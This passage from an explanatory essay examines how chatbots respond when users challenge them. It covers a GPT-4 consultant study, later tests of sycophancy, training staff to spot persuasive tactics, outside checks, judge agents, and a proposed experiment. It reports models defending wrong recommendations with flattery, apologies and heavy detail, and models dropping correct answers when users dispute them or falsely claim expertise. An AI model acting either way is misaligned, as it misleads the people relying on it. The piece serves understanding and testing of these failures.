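Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, raises this objection and others. He argues that a language model told to "validate" its answer imitates what a person would do, as its designers intended. He also finds the Greek categories of rhetoric dated and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable opinion, as a business student might against a professor.

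In the larger experiment, researchers marked recommendations as right or wrong, and the human graders and GPT-4 agreed on more than 95% of the marks. This answers only part of the objection, because high agreement shows that graders could tell whether a consultant had picked the brand in the answer key, but not that the key was the only defensible choice. The escalation matters most if GPT-4 was wrong, because a consultant who gave in when it was right ended up with a better recommendation.

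### Whether current models dig in or give way

Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The study records how one old model behaved, and most tests of later models have found the opposite fault.

*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026. The researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given about climate change. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. The report does not give separate results for each model, so Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure (simple disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and invented evidence) on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, and it stopped saying that the claim was wrong after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

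Other tests had similar results. University of Arizona News reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that seven models were vulnerable to misinformed users, a weakness that a single question might not reveal. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found a trend towards sycophancy in newer models.

Most of these tests began with a correct answer and a mistaken user, whereas the consultants were supposed to correct a mistaken model. A model that too easily changes right answers to short factual questions might also change wrong ones easily, or it might still keep to a long analysis it has just written. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* is more informative here because it tests models under both misleading and corrective pressure, but its questions come from standard tests of knowledge and safety and differ greatly from a judgement about which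 brand to back.

The recent evidence therefore makes it unlikely that stubbornness is the usual fault of today's general-purpose chatbots, though they may still sometimes defend a bad recommendation. The evidence also has little bearing on chatbots instructed to argue, since a company can tell its sales chatbot to answer every objection, whatever the underlying model would do by default.

### Training staff to spot the tactics

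The researchers recommend that companies offer training in spotting tactics, but they did not test that training. State of AI goes further, describing the study's 14 tactics as a checklist and making the plausible but untested prediction that reviewers who can name a tactic will be harder to overwhelm.

Honest corrections also contain many of these moves. Suppose a consultant points out that GPT-4 used the wrong year's revenue. In both a good reply and a bad one, GPT-4 would admit the mistake, thank the consultant and present a new calculation, but in the bad one the calculation would be wrong or would not support the conclusion. Someone trained to spot apologies, praise and tables would be equally suspicious of both replies, so the consultant has to check the numbers to tell them apart.

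Employees would also find it hard to apply a list of 14 tactics in the middle of a task, given how often the DISARM researchers disagreed about their labels. AI's advantage in the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues came from the large amount of information it provided, but employees cannot treat that as a warning sign because information is what they use the chatbot for. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that about 90% of participants did better with GPT-4 on a creative product task, so training that made them dismiss its output in general would have led most of them to do worse.

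Training based on the 2023 findings could also mislead people who use newer models. When a chatbot backs down, staff who expect it to defend its mistakes may take that as proof that they were right. If the model yields easily, its backing down is very weak evidence, and there is no persuasive tactic for them to spot.

These objections might not apply to a more modest lesson, which would teach staff that a chatbot's reply to a challenge is not a second opinion, however long or apologetic, and that they need to check the answer another way. This lesson is also untested, but it does not depend on whether the model keeps or changes its answer when challenged.

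### Checking inside the chat

Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, argue that a review inside the same chat is not independent. The consultant study's researchers likewise advise people to check facts outside the chat. Persuasion is one reason to do so. Another is that a check is useful only if it gives different results for right and wrong answers, which may not happen if the model tends to defend its answers or to give in when challenged.

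An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a chatbot's recommendations are right 70% of the time. A user checks one of them by challenging the chatbot, by asking a second AI that shares many of the first one's errors, or by consulting an independent source. The middle columns of this table are assumptions, and the last two follow from them:

| Check | Supports a right answer | Supports a wrong answer | Chance the answer is right if the check supports it | Chance it is right if the check does not |
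|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging a stubborn chatbot | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Challenging a compliant chatbot | 20% | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| Asking a second, similar AI | 90% | 50% | 81% | 32% |
| Consulting an independent source | 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |

The stubborn chatbot keeps nearly all its answers when challenged, so its defence of an answer raises the user's confidence by only one point. The compliant chatbot abandons its answer in 83% of cases, and two-thirds of those abandoned answers were right, so a user who treats the change as a correction will usually reject a right answer. The independent source is a much better guide, whether it confirms or contradicts the chatbot's answer, because its verdict does not depend on what the chatbot or the user has argued.

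Questioning the chatbot is still useful because a user can ask for the source of a figure, the steps of a calculation or the strongest case for a different brand, and then check the answer elsewhere. Most DISARM users who pushed back disputed the content or redirected the chatbot, and either can produce something the user can check. The reply should carry little weight until someone has checked it.

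The researchers also suggest asking the chatbot for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. This may make weak reasoning easier to see, but it is more likely to change the tone of the answers than their accuracy. Similarly, the prompting lessons that Koyuturk and colleagues tested changed GPT-4o's replies but did not improve people's final decisions.

### Checking outside the chat

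No experiment appears to have compared people who check claims inside a chat with people who check them outside it. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, in which later corrections reversed the beliefs that the chatbot had instilled. This suggests that accurate information can undo AI persuasion even when people did not resist it at the time. But the researchers supplied the corrections, and a user who already believes a chatbot has little reason to look for them.

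Checking claims against outside sources also takes time. In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Checking them all at two minutes each would take well over an hour, several times as long as the conversation. People would have to choose the few claims that matter most to the conclusion, which requires some understanding of the subject.

Checking claims one by one can also fail to protect users from an advocate that selects true facts. A user who checked the British campaign chatbot's claims would have confirmed nearly all of them and might have come away more convinced. Users need to find what the advocate left out, either by reading an opposing source or, for the clothing brands, by comparing all of them on the same measures before asking the chatbot for its choice.

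Companies can take some of this work off their staff. Walsh reports that the researchers recommend "judge agents", AI systems whose only job is to criticise another system's output, and State of AI adds that they suggest having several models criticise one another. A judge that sees only the data and the recommendation isn't exposed to the flattery and apologies in the conversation. But if it resembles the first model, it may make the same mistakes, which is the assumption behind the third row of the table. A judge told to find fault may also object to sound recommendations, so a company would need to test it on both good and bad ones.

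A direct comparison of these approaches would not be hard to run. Researchers could give professionals cases with agreed answers and have a chatbot recommend the right option in half of them and the wrong one in the rest, defending every recommendation. They would randomly assign each professional to get training in the chatbot's tactics, ten minutes with an outside source, comments from a judge agent, or ten extra minutes to question the chatbot. The outcome should be the share of final decisions that are correct, so that distrusting every recommendation does not count as success.
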